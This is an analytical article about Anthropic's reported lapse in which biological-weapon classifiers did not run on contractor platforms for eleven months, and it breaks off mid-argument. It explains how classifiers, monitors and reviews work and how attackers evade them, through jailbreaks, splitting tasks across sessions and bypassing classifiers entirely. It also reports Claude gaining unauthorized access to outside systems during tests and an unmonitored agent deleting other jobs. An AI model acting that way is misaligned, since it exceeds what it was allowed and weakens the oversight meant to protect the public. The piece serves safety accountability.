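# Anthropic's bioweapon classifier gap and its Responsible Scaling Policy commitments

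## What are the Responsible Scaling Policy, ASL-3 and the biological classifiers?

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models, disclosed in its *Risk Report* (2026) that its filters that block help with biological weapons had not run for eleven months on the platforms where outside contractors converse with Claude. About 50,000 people produced some 133 million exchanges there in that time, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic had publicly committed to safeguards of this kind in its Responsible Scaling Policy, so the disclosure raises the questions of whether the company broke its own rules and whether anyone exploited the gap.

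### The policy and who enforces it

The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is Anthropic's plan for managing catastrophic risks from its own models. The company first issued it in September 2023, in the spirit of a framework from METR, an AI safety non-profit. Through version 2, Anthropic named in advance a level of ability at which a model would become too dangerous for its existing protections (a capability threshold) and the stronger protections it would then need (the required safeguards). The company could still deploy a model that had passed the threshold, as long as those safeguards, or interim measures of equal strength, were in place.

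The policy binds only Anthropic. The company calls it "our voluntary framework" in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and deals with legal duties, such as those under California's AI safety law SB 53, in separate documents. Vendors and contractors are not parties to the policy, so Anthropic has to use its own controls to ensure they meet any of the policy's requirements that apply to them.

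Enforcement is also internal. The Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), an Anthropic executive, approves deployment decisions, oversees how the company carries out the policy, receives reports of noncompliance and interprets unclear passages. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the officer had to tell the Board of Directors promptly about any breach that posed material risk, while minor cases could wait for a quarterly summary. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), an independent body with oversight powers, receives the main safety documents, and the Board consults it before changing the policy. Anthropic has also committed to a roughly yearly third-party review, which checks whether the company followed its procedures, not whether the results were safe.

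The policy relies heavily on one executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who both runs it and decides whether the company has complied with it. Under version 2.2, staff could bypass the officer only to report the officer's own conduct. Under version 3.4, they can also take a report to at least one executive who does not answer to the officer.

Anthropic has reported its own lapses before. It keeps a public log of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026), and the October 2024 entry lists a few cases from the policy's first year in which the company fell short. For example, one round of evaluations finished three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic found these lapses in its own review and itself judged that they posed minimal risk.

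Four versions of the policy matter to the gap.

| Version | In force from | Main changes | Relation to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Narrowed the rules on theft of models, leaving out sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state | In force when the gap opened, and for most of its length |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Complete rewrite; introduced Risk Reports and public safety roadmaps | Took effect with the gap still open |
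| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clarified the threshold for automated AI research; confirmed that Anthropic may pause development even where the policy does not require it | Took effect in the month the gap closed |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Let a Risk Report describe the company as of a date up to 30 days before publication; required Anthropic to disclose redactions | In force when Anthropic disclosed the gap |

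Version 3.0 changed the policy most. Anthropic argued that the overall danger depends on what all AI developers do, and that a careful company that stopped alone could leave AI development to careless ones. It therefore separated what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. Version 3.0 also introduced the Risk Report, a company-wide assessment due every three to six months. The table omits two later versions: 3.2 (29 April 2026), which gave the Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and 3.3 (26 May 2026), which revised the threshold for novel weapons.

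### CBRN-3, CB-1 and the decision of May 2025

The threshold that concerns biological weapons in version 2 is CBRN-3, where the letters stand for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. A model reaches it when it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. Anthropic's yardstick is what the same people could have achieved with the online resources of 2023, supposing that they have funding and up to a year but no specialist knowledge to begin with. The company concedes that this comparison is hard to make in practice. The reason for drawing the line at beginners is one of numbers: a model past CBRN-3 could greatly increase the count of people able to do this sort of damage, and Anthropic saw no clear reason to expect defenses to improve in step. (A higher threshold, CBRN-4, concerns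 substantial help to state weapons programs.)

Anthropic's more recent documents use the label CB-1 for a closely related idea. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of third-party notes on the model card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use chemical or biological weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". Version 3.4 of the policy has the same threshold without the label. The threshold no longer covers radiological and nuclear weapons, and it is now limited to known weapons, with a separate threshold for novel ones. It still concerns help given to people with a general scientific education and no experience of weapons work. The notes also report Anthropic's judgment that Mythos Preview had probably crossed the CB-1 threshold.

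Crossing CBRN-3 required AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which is a level of protection, not a grade of model. It consists of a security standard, which protects the model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up the model) against theft, and a deployment standard, which protects against misuse by people with ordinary access to the model. The classifiers are part of the deployment standard.

Anthropic activated ASL-3 on 22 May 2025, with the release of Claude Opus 4, without having established that the model had crossed the CBRN-3 threshold. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how Anthropic reached this decision. Its previous leading model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had stayed sufficiently far below the threshold but had improved somewhat on tasks that stand in for steps in making a biological weapon. After launching that model, Anthropic decided to apply the stronger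 protections to its next most advanced model whether or not the evidence showed they were required, partly to have them ready before they were needed and partly to start learning from their faults. Opus 4 then did clearly better than its predecessor on the weapons-related tests, and some of the outside experts who tested it told Anthropic that it behaved qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4 improved only modestly, and Anthropic did not think it came near the threshold.

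In its announcement, Anthropic presented the step as erring on the side of caution and said it might remove or adjust the protections if Opus 4 turned out to fall short of the threshold. The protections still seem better described as provisional than optional, because version 2.2 required Anthropic to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below it. Anthropic wrote that it "could not rule out the need" for ASL-3 for Opus 4, but it was still running its evaluations, so it is debatable whether that rule already applied.

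The uncertainty has since shrunk. In August 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Fable 5, one of its newer models, can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could significantly help a malicious actor.

### How the classifiers work

A blocking biological classifier is a second language model that checks both the user's messages and Claude's replies in real time. In an October 2024 plan, Anthropic described a classifier for replies that would update its score as Claude generated each token (a word or piece of a word). A reply can therefore be stopped partway, at the point where it turns harmful.

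To build the classifiers, Anthropic first wrote a document, which it calls a constitution, describing which uses of Claude are prohibited, which are clearly fine, and which are possibly permissible but close enough to weapons work to raise concern. Language models then generated many artificial requests and answers for each category, and Anthropic trained the classifiers on these examples to block harmful exchanges and allow the rest. The middle category is difficult because it includes work such as making a live vaccine, which requires scientists to grow the pathogen it protects against.

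At first, in May 2025, the classifiers covered only biological weapons, and Anthropic did not design them to withhold single, commonly available facts. It gave the chemical formula of sarin, a nerve agent, as an example of something they might block but did not need to. Specialists, including people at the consultancy Deloitte and the biosecurity organization SecureBio, told Anthropic that producing such weapons takes much knowledge and skill and often fails, and that a model would help mostly through repeated interactions over a long period. On this view, a single answer matters little, and the serious danger is a universal jailbreak, a method of prompting that reliably defeats the safeguards on question after question. By the same reasoning, long, persistent conversations are the main concern when the classifiers are off.

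The classifiers are one of several safeguards. Claude is also trained to refuse dangerous requests, a protection that predates ASL-3. Offline monitors, which are slower and more capable than the classifiers, review conversations afterward. They cannot stop a reply, but they can detect a breach the classifiers missed, provided a record of the conversation exists. Anthropic also pays outside researchers who find and report universal jailbreaks, through a bounty program set up with the security company HackerOne, and it has other firms watch forums and black markets for jailbreaks in circulation. It aims to retrain the classifiers against any newly discovered jailbreak within days or weeks.

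Some customers have legitimate reasons to ask questions that a classifier would block. Anthropic can exempt these organizations if it has an established relationship with them and has checked their legitimacy, basic security and record of compliance. It continues to monitor exempt users and can switch the classifiers back on if it suspects misuse. An unfiltered conversation is therefore not a failure of ASL-3 if Anthropic chose the user carefully and kept other controls in place of the classifiers.

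### How well they work

Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the design in *Constitutional Classifiers* (January 2025). They invited outside testers to find a universal jailbreak against a version of Claude with classifiers attached. A language model scored each attempt by comparing Claude's answer with a list of the points a full answer would contain, and the attempt succeeded only if the answer covered enough of them. In more than 3,000 estimated hours of testing, no tester found one method that got answers as detailed as an unguarded model's to most of the test questions.

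That result came from an early prototype that refused too many harmless requests to be practical. The team then built a lighter version and evaluated it with automated tests. It raised refusals in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7 percent. The strongest evidence from human testers and the evidence of practicality therefore come from two different systems. Testing after launch, including the bounty program, had found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks by May 2025, and Anthropic said it had found remedies for them.

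*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) introduced a second generation of the system in January 2026. It combined classifiers that judge a reply together with the conversation around it, probes (small detectors that read the model's internal activity directly), and a two-stage arrangement in which a check that needs little compute screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to one that needs more. The new system refused 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic and used about a fortieth of the compute of the team's own baseline. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), its American counterpart CAISI and the research organization FAR.AI attacked versions of the system. Outside testing of this kind seems to matter a good deal. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, concluded from the August Risk Report that UK AISI finds new jailbreaks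 much better than Anthropic's other channels do.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with classifiers that blocked almost every question about biology, accepting that this would affect many harmless users. The system passes blocked requests to Claude Opus 5, a model with less biological ability. On 7 August 2026, a week before the disclosure, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a more precise version. The company had rewritten the constitution to specify benign uses in detail, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In its own tests, the number of biology requests diverted to Opus 5 fell by about 85 percent. Questions about lab results or symptoms now mostly reach Fable 5, while those about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5. Anthropic gave no comparable figure for harmful requests that the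 classifier misses, so the 85 percent drop shows that the model became more convenient to use but little about whether protection changed. The company wrote only that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research.

### What human feedback contractors do

All of these figures describe classifiers that are running. The classifiers were not running on the human feedback platforms. The people on those platforms were not ordinary customers, and most were not Anthropic employees.

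AI companies train their models partly on human judgments. Usually, a contractor types a request, reads two or more answers from the model and marks the best one. The company trains a second model to predict these choices, then uses its predictions to steer the first model toward answers people prefer. The same contractors may also write sample conversations or check answers for errors, and most of this work is unrelated to weapons.

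Red-teaming, in which testers deliberately ask for harmful things, is the exception. Its purpose is to find where the model complies so that the company can train it to refuse. A blocking classifier can interfere with part of this work. If it cuts off a reply, the tester cannot tell whether Claude would have refused unaided, and the company loses the example it needed. Testers who are probing the classifiers themselves do need them switched on. Safety mechanisms could also hide what a model can do in tests of dangerous ability, so version 2.2 of the policy provides for running those tests on models without such mechanisms. Anthropic had changed the policy in October 2024 to allow safety testing under a combination of access controls and monitoring instead of the full public safeguards.

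That reasoning applies to people whose task requires a model without safeguards, but not obviously to a contractor who compares two cover letters. Yet the platforms gave both kinds of worker much the same freedom. The Next Web reported that the vast majority of those with access could hold open-ended conversations with the models, rather than only rate a fixed set of answers.

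## What happened on the contractor platforms between May 2025 and April 2026?

The Next Web dates the failure from May 2025, the month Anthropic activated ASL-3, so the biological classifiers had never run on the human feedback platforms before they started there in April 2026.

### One setting, two effects

The cause was a flag, a label that determines how Anthropic's systems handle a request. This one marked traffic as internal use and turned off blocking, which can be useful in safety testing. But all traffic from the human feedback platforms also carried the flag, so Anthropic's systems treated requests from tens of thousands of outside contractors as if they came from staff.

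It is unclear how that happened. Anthropic's own teams worked on the same infrastructure as the contractors, so perhaps somebody set the flag for all of it with employees in mind. This is a guess, because The Next Web does not report who set the flag or whether anyone thought about the contractors when ASL-3 took effect.

The setting also disabled logging of the classifiers' flags, although Anthropic kept the transcripts, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the cybersecurity blog ai.rud.is. The Next Web quotes the Risk Report's statement that flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". Reviewers therefore had no record of which of the 133 million exchanges had been flagged.

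The failure was very hard to see because the setting turned off both blocking and record-keeping. If it had turned off only the blocking, the first dangerous conversation would have left a record, and a reviewer following it up would have found a reply that the classifiers should have stopped. If it had turned off only the records, the classifiers would still have stopped the reply. With both off, the platforms produced no warnings, just as they would have if nobody had made a dangerous request.

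The one clue was the absence of classifier records from the contractors. Some of them were red-teamers, and Anthropic's later search of the transcripts found red-teaming conversations with harmful biological content. Working classifiers should have regularly produced a few records from these people. Anyone who checked the count should have found zero odd, unless they assumed that red-teaming was exempt.

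Mowshowitz worries less about the mistake itself than about how long such mistakes tend to last and how much traffic they affect. His review of the Risk Report covers other examples. Filters meant to keep certain transcripts out of Claude's training data were misconfigured for several generations of models before anyone noticed. In another case, an employee's AI agents were running unmonitored on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources, and Anthropic found out only because one of them deleted a large number of other jobs.

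Failures like this probably last because ordinary work goes on without the missing control. The contractors could do their work at least as easily without the classifiers, so they had no reason to complain, unlike a customer whose harmless question gets blocked.

### How much traffic went unfiltered

The 133 million exchanges were spread over about 50,000 people, an average of about 2,660 per person. Over eleven months, that comes to about 400,000 a day, or between four and five every second. No team of people could have read them at that pace, so any detection at the time would have had to start with automatic flags.

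The average is a poor guide to any one contractor's activity. Someone active for the whole period would have reached it with eight exchanges a day, while someone who did all their work in a single month would have needed almost ninety a day. Since long, persistent conversations are the main concern, the total would matter less than how it divides among the 50,000 contractors and how many separate conversations it represents. The same average could come from a group in which a few people had long technical conversations and thousands only compared short answers.

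The 133 million also covers every subject that contractors discussed, so it is no guide to how many people asked for something dangerous.

### Which models the contractors could reach

Neither The Next Web nor ai.rud.is lists the models that were available on the platforms during the gap. The gap matters only for models that should have had the classifiers, the earliest of which is Opus 4. The latest model it could have affected is Claude Mythos Preview, which appeared in April 2026. A few contractors used Mythos Preview that month outside their assigned work, in the separate incident described below. This suggests that their assignments did not include it, though other contractors may have had legitimate access.

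A list of models would help because Anthropic's models improved a good deal after Opus 4. An unfiltered conversation in March 2026 was therefore probably more useful to a would-be attacker than one in June 2025.

The press accounts also leave unclear whether the contractors were talking to finished models. Contractors' judgments feed into training, so some contractors may have worked with versions that had not completed their safety training and would refuse less reliably than the public version.

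### Who vetted the contractors

Outside vendors, not Anthropic, hired and vetted the contractors. In a passage quoted by The Next Web, Anthropic wrote that the screening at many of these vendors could not have stopped "even CB-1 threat actors".

The word "even" matters because CB-1 actors, who have only a basic technical background, are the least skilled attackers the policy covers. The classifiers exist to stop these actors, since a state program has its own experts. So the check used in place of the classifiers was weak against the group the classifiers were meant to stop.

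Anthropic wrote in a footnote that before April 2026, a threat actor could probably have found a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Red-teaming would have suited an attacker well because repeated questions about pathogens seem like part of the job, while they would look suspicious from a contractor who was supposed to be comparing cover letters.

None of this means that anyone tried. An attacker would have needed a reason to think that a labeling job came with an unfiltered model, and it is hard to see how an outsider would have learned this when Anthropic had missed it. A contractor already in the job could have found out more easily, by asking a few questions and noticing that the answers weren't blocked. The more realistic worry is probably a contractor who stumbled on the gap, and vendors' screening does little about someone who forms a bad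 intention only after being hired. It is also unclear how many of the 50,000 worked for vendors with poor screening, since Anthropic wrote "many" and The Next Web gives no number.

### Why open-ended conversation matters

The danger also depended on what the contractors could do with their access. A person who rates a fixed set of answers chosen by the company might come across something sensitive by chance, but they cannot ask for it or ask follow-up questions about it.

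The vast majority of the 50,000 contractors could hold open-ended conversations, in which they could choose the subject, supply details, describe what had gone wrong and ask what to try next. Anthropic's threat model is about this kind of sustained help.

Mowshowitz doubts that an attacker would need prolonged help. He argues that one might be stuck at only a single point or a few, and that one conversation could be enough to get past them. If he is right, open-ended access matters just as much, because the attacker still has to be able to ask the question they are stuck on, but short conversations are less reassuring.

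### What stayed on

The classifiers are one of six layers of protection in Anthropic's report on its ASL-3 deployment safeguards. If one layer fails, the others are meant to limit the damage, but most of the other layers could do little on the human feedback platforms.

The classifiers were off, and their flags did not reach any reviewer, which removed at least part of the offline monitoring. The vendors largely controlled who had access. The other three layers, the bug bounty, threat intelligence and rapid response, all deal with jailbreaks, so they are useful only where traffic passes through a classifier. Mowshowitz makes a similar point in general terms, saying that if he heard somebody had got around Anthropic's classifiers, he would think there was a good chance they had avoided the classifiers altogether, without a jailbreak.

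That left Claude's own training as the main safeguard against giving contractors harmful answers. Refusals are part of the model, so a flag that controls a separate classifier does not remove them, and Claude would normally have refused a contractor who simply asked for help with a weapon. But Anthropic added the classifiers because determined users can talk a model out of refusing, and the red-teamers on these platforms were paid to practice doing that.

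Anthropic could search the stored transcripts afterward for signs of misuse across the whole period, because the setting deleted the flags but not the conversations. The transcripts could not stop an answer, but they may have deterred misuse a little. Contractors produce data for a living and presumably know that the company keeps what they type, so an attacker who thought about it would have had to assume that somebody might read the conversation.

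### How Anthropic found and closed the gap

The gap ended in April 2026. The Next Web, ai.rud.is and Mowshowitz all describe the failure in some detail, but none of them explains how Anthropic discovered it, who did so, on which day the classifiers began to run, or what the immediate technical fix was. Presumably Anthropic either removed the internal-use flag from the platforms' traffic or changed what the flag did.

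The missing explanation of how the gap was found matters for judging Anthropic's controls. If a routine audit found it, the company has a process that works, if slowly. If an engineer came across it while looking into something else, the discovery was luck, and the gap could easily have lasted longer.

Anthropic missed a good opportunity to find the gap when it wrote its first Risk Report, published in February 2026, nine months after the gap began. It has since acknowledged that it did not consider the human feedback platforms as a source of risk in that report. This may explain much of why the gap lasted eleven months, since a company is unlikely to test whether its safeguards run on a system it has not identified as a source of risk.

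### The API key incident of April 2026

In the same month, an outside tip alerted Anthropic to a different problem. A few contractors at data-labeling vendors had obtained an API key, a code for sending requests directly to models, and had used it to reach models outside their assigned work. These models included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable, which the company had released only to a limited group of testers.

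According to The Next Web, the route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview running without blocking classifiers for biology. Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. This shows that the company can act quickly once it knows of a problem, but the 90 minutes exclude the weeks before it knew.

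The contractors did not get the model's weights, reach customers' data or breach Anthropic's core networks. Without the weights they could not run their own copy, and they lost the use of Mythos Preview when Anthropic cut them off. According to ai.rud.is, their access ran through the vendors' environment, not the production API that paying customers use. Anthropic checked the logs and judged the risk low. Mowshowitz agrees that the contractors probably did not use the model for biological weapons. His main worry is distillation, in which somebody uses a model's answers to train another model.

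This may be an incident the press had already reported. According to The Next Web, Bloomberg reported on 21 April 2026 that a small group in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it. The group showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, and a source said it had not used the model for cybersecurity (SiliconANGLE, 2026). One member was a contractor for Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access "through one of our third-party vendor environments".

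The two accounts match on the month, the model and the vendor environment, and two separate cases this similar would be a considerable coincidence. But Bloomberg described a forum group with one contractor in it, while the Risk Report, as The Next Web summarizes it, concerns a few contractors at more than one vendor. None of these outlets says the two cases are the same.

The API key incident and the gap were different kinds of failure, though both involved vendors' contractors, ended in April 2026 and let people use a model without biological classifiers. The people who used the API key knew, or should have known, that they were going beyond their assigned work. The 50,000 had permission to use the platforms and, as far as anyone has reported, mostly did their jobs, so the mistake in their case was Anthropic's. The gap was also far larger and lasted many times longer, although the API key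 gave access to a model that was probably more dangerous than most of those on the platforms.

Anthropic's Risk Report covers the API key incident and the classifier gap in separate, consecutive subsections. The Next Web, ai.rud.is and Mowshowitz report no link between them, and for now the timing is the only evidence for one. The investigation into the API key may have led Anthropic to the gap, since engineers examining how contractors had reached Mythos Preview would have had reason to ask why no classifier was running. The same internal-use flag might also explain why Mythos Preview had no classifiers on that route.

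## Did anyone misuse the unfiltered access?

There is no known case of anyone using the gap to get help with a biological weapon. The evidence is Anthropic's search of stored conversations after it found the problem. That search would probably have caught a contractor who strayed into asking about weapons during an unrelated task, but it could easily have missed someone who had taken a red-teaming job to get that help.

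### How Anthropic searched the conversations

Because the platforms had recorded no classifier flags, Anthropic had to start from the raw transcripts. It instructed Claude Sonnet 5, one of its mid-sized models, to flag harmful biological content. According to The Next Web, Sonnet 5 reviewed every message written by a person during the affected period and rated 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

Anthropic's own teams, who worked on the same infrastructure, had produced 757 of these. Red-teaming exercises accounted for 378 of the other 440. Staff read all of the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts.

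| Origin of the flagged transcripts | Flagged | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | None reported |
| Red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30 |
| Everything else | 62 | 62 |
| Total | 1,197 | 92 |

The readers found no clearly concerning misuse. They did find what Anthropic calls a handful of potentially dual-use conversations, which could serve either legitimate science or weapons work. The Next Web does not report what these were about, or whether they came from the 62 or from the random sample of 30. This matters because each one found in the random sample would represent about a dozen of the 378.

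The result for ordinary contractors is fairly reassuring. Even if a different person wrote each of the 62 transcripts, only about one contractor in 800 wrote something outside red-teaming that Sonnet 5 rated as high risk, and a staff member checked every case. Any misuse in this group would have to be in conversations that the scan did not flag or staff misjudged.

Anthropic may have had good reason to set aside the 757 internal transcripts, since its employees test dangerous abilities and can have permission to work without classifiers. But these transcripts were the largest group, and if nobody read them, people reviewed only about 8 percent of everything the scan flagged.

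### What the scan could have missed

The Next Web, ai.rud.is and Mowshowitz don't report the scan's miss rate, the share of harmful conversations that it fails to flag. Without that rate, it is hard to know how reassuring a low number of flags is.

Anthropic does publish such figures for other detectors. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude rates the safety of each conversation just after answering. With Fable 5, the method flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier had marked as potentially harmful, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. Because the comparison was with another classifier, these figures measure agreement between two automated systems. If the 62 transcripts were 94 percent of what the Sonnet 5 scan was looking for, it would have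 missed about four more, or about 17 if they were 78 percent. The methods are too different for either number to be an estimate, but they give an idea of the scale.

The true miss rate could well be higher, because a detector that raises few false alarms usually misses more. If the average conversation on the platforms ran to ten exchanges, there were about 13 million conversations, and a false-positive rate of 1 percent would have produced about 130,000 false alarms. Sonnet 5 flagged only 1,197 transcripts. This is partly because it was scanning only for biology, which most contractors presumably never discussed, but it must also have been fairly selective. Still, the scan caught more than blatant requests, since a reading of the 62 transcripts found nothing clearly concerning.

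Anthropic could have estimated Sonnet 5's miss rate from data it already had. It knew which conversations came from red-teaming exercises, and red-teamers must have deliberately asked for harmful biological content in some of them, so it could have counted how many of those Sonnet 5 flagged. It could also have run the original blocking classifiers over the stored transcripts to see which replies they would have stopped. Neither check appears in the published accounts.

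Another limitation was that the scan covered only the human turns, when the dangerous information is in Claude's answers. A message like "go on" or "why didn't that work?" can't be judged without the reply before it, and a request framed as fiction may look harmless even when the answer is not. The scan also couldn't distinguish requests that Claude refused from those it answered in full. Staff could presumably see Claude's replies in the transcripts they opened, but they opened only those the scan had flagged. The blocking classifiers, by contrast, check both sides of a conversation. Scanning only the human turns presumably saved a lot of computing, since Claude's answers tend to be longer than the questions, and a person's messages are a reasonable place to look for intent.

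A patient attacker could also have spread the work over many conversations. Anthropic makes this point in the Risk Report when it argues for keeping customers' data for 30 days. According to ai.rud.is's summary, the steps in developing a biological weapon may each look harmless and be recognizable only when viewed together. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic's report on users it has caught, gives examples from other fields. A group in Yemen that was developing guided weapons divided its work among sessions so that no single session revealed the purpose. Claude refused nine in ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but the safeguards worked less consistently once he broke the job into smaller pieces.

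The scan would have been much better at catching this tactic if Anthropic had reviewed each contractor's transcripts together. Press reports describe the results only in terms of individual transcripts, so it is unclear whether the company did this.

Another Anthropic search from the same summer missed an incident, which is a reason for some caution. In July 2026 the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to real outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search relied on AI agents, partly for speed, and overlooked a set of relevant transcripts. Anthropic came across those transcripts in August while preparing material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found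 the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

The July mistake was about which transcripts to search. That should have been easier to get right on the contractor platforms, where Anthropic could include every transcript. But the repeat search did find the cases that were already known, and a review of the biological gap could use the same useful check.

### What a sample of 30 can show

Staff read only 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts. Even if Sonnet 5 flagged every harmful conversation and none of those 30 was misuse, some of the other 348 could have been.

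If 35 of the 378 transcripts involved misuse, a random draw of 30 would miss all 35 with a probability of roughly (1 − 35/378)³⁰, or about one in twenty. So with 95 percent confidence, no more than about 9 percent of the transcripts, or some 35, involved misuse. This upper limit is no reason to think that there were 35 such transcripts, or any at all.

The sample is a much weaker test for rare misuse. If exactly one of the 378 transcripts came from a real attacker, staff had an 8 percent chance of picking it. If five did, the chance of picking at least one was still only about one in three. The worry was that misuse might have happened once or twice, not that it was common among red-teamers, and a sample of 30 would probably miss such rare cases.

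Anthropic expects attackers to need help over a long period. If so, one attacker would probably have left several flagged transcripts, which somewhat raises the chance that at least one was in the sample. With 20 flagged transcripts, that chance rises to about 82 percent, though a reader would still have had to recognize the attacker's transcript.

One person could have read the remaining 348 transcripts in only about a month, at half an hour each.

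### Red-teamers and the hiring footnote

The sampling matters more because Anthropic conceded in a footnote that a vendor could probably have hired a threat actor as a red-teamer. That person's conversations would have been among the 378 flagged from red-teamers, and staff read fewer than one in twelve of those. Staff did read every flagged transcript from the contractors whose work gave them no reason to ask about weapons, but a threat actor hired as a red-teamer could have explained such questions as part of the job.

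This makes the review decent evidence about opportunists. A contractor who noticed that the model was unusually forthcoming and started asking about pathogens during a task about cover letters would have had no red-teaming label to explain the questions. If the scan flagged the conversation, someone would have read it. The review is weak evidence about anyone who planned ahead.

Reading all 378 would have helped, but perhaps less than hoped, because an attacker would ask for the same things as an honest red-teamer, and the two transcripts could be identical. A pattern across many conversations would be more likely to give the attacker away. The attacker might keep asking for detail after Claude had complied, when a tester would have recorded the failure and moved on. They might also return to one subject for weeks while their assignments changed.

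A reviewer would need each person's full history and a list of their assigned tasks to see such a pattern. Vendors' personnel records might also help, since the flagged red-teaming transcripts came from at most 378 people, few enough to investigate individually. Anthropic may have done some of this, but the review as reported examined the transcripts, not the people who wrote them.

### Why Anthropic thinks harm was very unlikely

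Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, though it also raised its overall risk rating for February. It cited the results of the review and the fact that most of the conversations were short.

The length matters because Anthropic expects an attacker to need sustained help. In its May 2025 report on the ASL-3 safeguards, it put this at "dozens of queries" over weeks if not months. That was about a year before the gap came to light, so Anthropic did not make up the argument to excuse the failure.

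Still, short conversations are weak evidence that any help was short-lived. A contractor could have opened a new conversation every day and continued where the last one stopped. The average contractor had about 2,660 exchanges during the gap, so 50 questions about a weapon would have been less than 2 percent of one person's activity. The word "mostly" is also little reassurance, because the danger would come from an unusual contractor rather than a typical one. It would be more useful to know the largest number of sensitive biological questions that any one person asked, and over how many weeks.

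Mowshowitz, who thinks one conversation could be enough, also objects to the Risk Report's related argument that models have poor strategic judgment and so are unlikely to give anyone much help in one interaction. He argues that this assumes the attacker lacks a strategy, when they might have a good plan and lack only some piece of technical knowledge.

Whether Anthropic or Mowshowitz is right probably depends on the attacker. Anthropic's argument seems better for someone with only a basic scientific education, who would likely run into one obstacle after another. Mowshowitz's objection is stronger for a trained biologist stuck on a single step, and a blocking classifier might have stopped that person too.

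Harm also seems unlikely for reasons unrelated to the transcripts. Claude was still trained to refuse dangerous requests. Very few people want to build a biological weapon, as Mowshowitz notes, and those who do face many barriers besides a lack of information. It would be surprising if the 50,000 people who signed up for data work included such a person by chance. Someone might have joined in order to misuse the access, but they would first have had to learn that the platforms were unfiltered.

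Together, these points make "very unlikely" a reasonable judgment. I think the rarity of such attackers supports it more than the review does, because the review would probably have found much the same thing if a single careful red-teamer had misused the access.

### Biological misuse by ordinary users

Anthropic has caught people using its ordinary services for worrying biological work. Its September 2026 threat report covers activity it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, a period that overlaps with the last months of the gap. Anthropic said it blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). WDBO (2026) describes unnamed actors who tried to use the models for research that could have led to such weapons.

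In one case from May 2026, a user asked Claude to write a grant proposal for gain-of-function research on the chikungunya virus, according to Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*. Such research gives a pathogen new or stronger properties. Anthropic's biological safety classifier flagged the request. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told The New York Times that nobody announces a plan to kill everybody, and called such cases "incredibly nuanced". Vaccine research can look much like weapons work. Anthropic said it had erred on the side of caution every time.

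Anthropic chose these cases for its report because they were the most notable and novel, so they show what suspicious use tends to look like but not how common biological misuse is. A request from a scientist with a plausible professional reason is more like the potentially dual-use conversations on the contractor platforms than an open request for a weapon. Anthropic acted against the scientists although their purpose was uncertain, but it reported no clearly concerning misuse in the contractors' conversations. It may have held its customers to a stricter standard, or the contractors' conversations may have been more innocent.

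The May case also came to light because a classifier flagged it. If a contractor had made the same request on a human feedback platform two months earlier, no reviewer would have received a flag.

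## Did the gap break the policy in force until February 2026?

The gap probably did break the policy. Version 2.2 of the policy covered the first nine of the gap's eleven months and, if traffic was steady, about 109 million of the 133 million exchanges. It allowed Anthropic to deploy a model like Claude Opus 4 only with the ASL-3 safeguards in place. The most important of those safeguards never ran on the contractor platforms, and Anthropic had nothing of similar strength there. The company apparently didn't know this, and some of the standard's wording is loose enough to support a defense, but other parts of the text count against that defense.

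### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opens with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm "unless we have implemented safety and security measures" that keep the risks acceptable. Under Section 6.1, Anthropic may deploy a model that is sufficiently far below the capability thresholds. It may also deploy a model that has passed a threshold if it has implemented the ASL-3 safeguards and confirmed that the model is well short of the next threshold.

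Opus 4 is a hard case because Anthropic activated ASL-3 for it as a precaution, and the policy may not have required the safeguards. If they were optional, leaving them off in some places would not have broken the policy.

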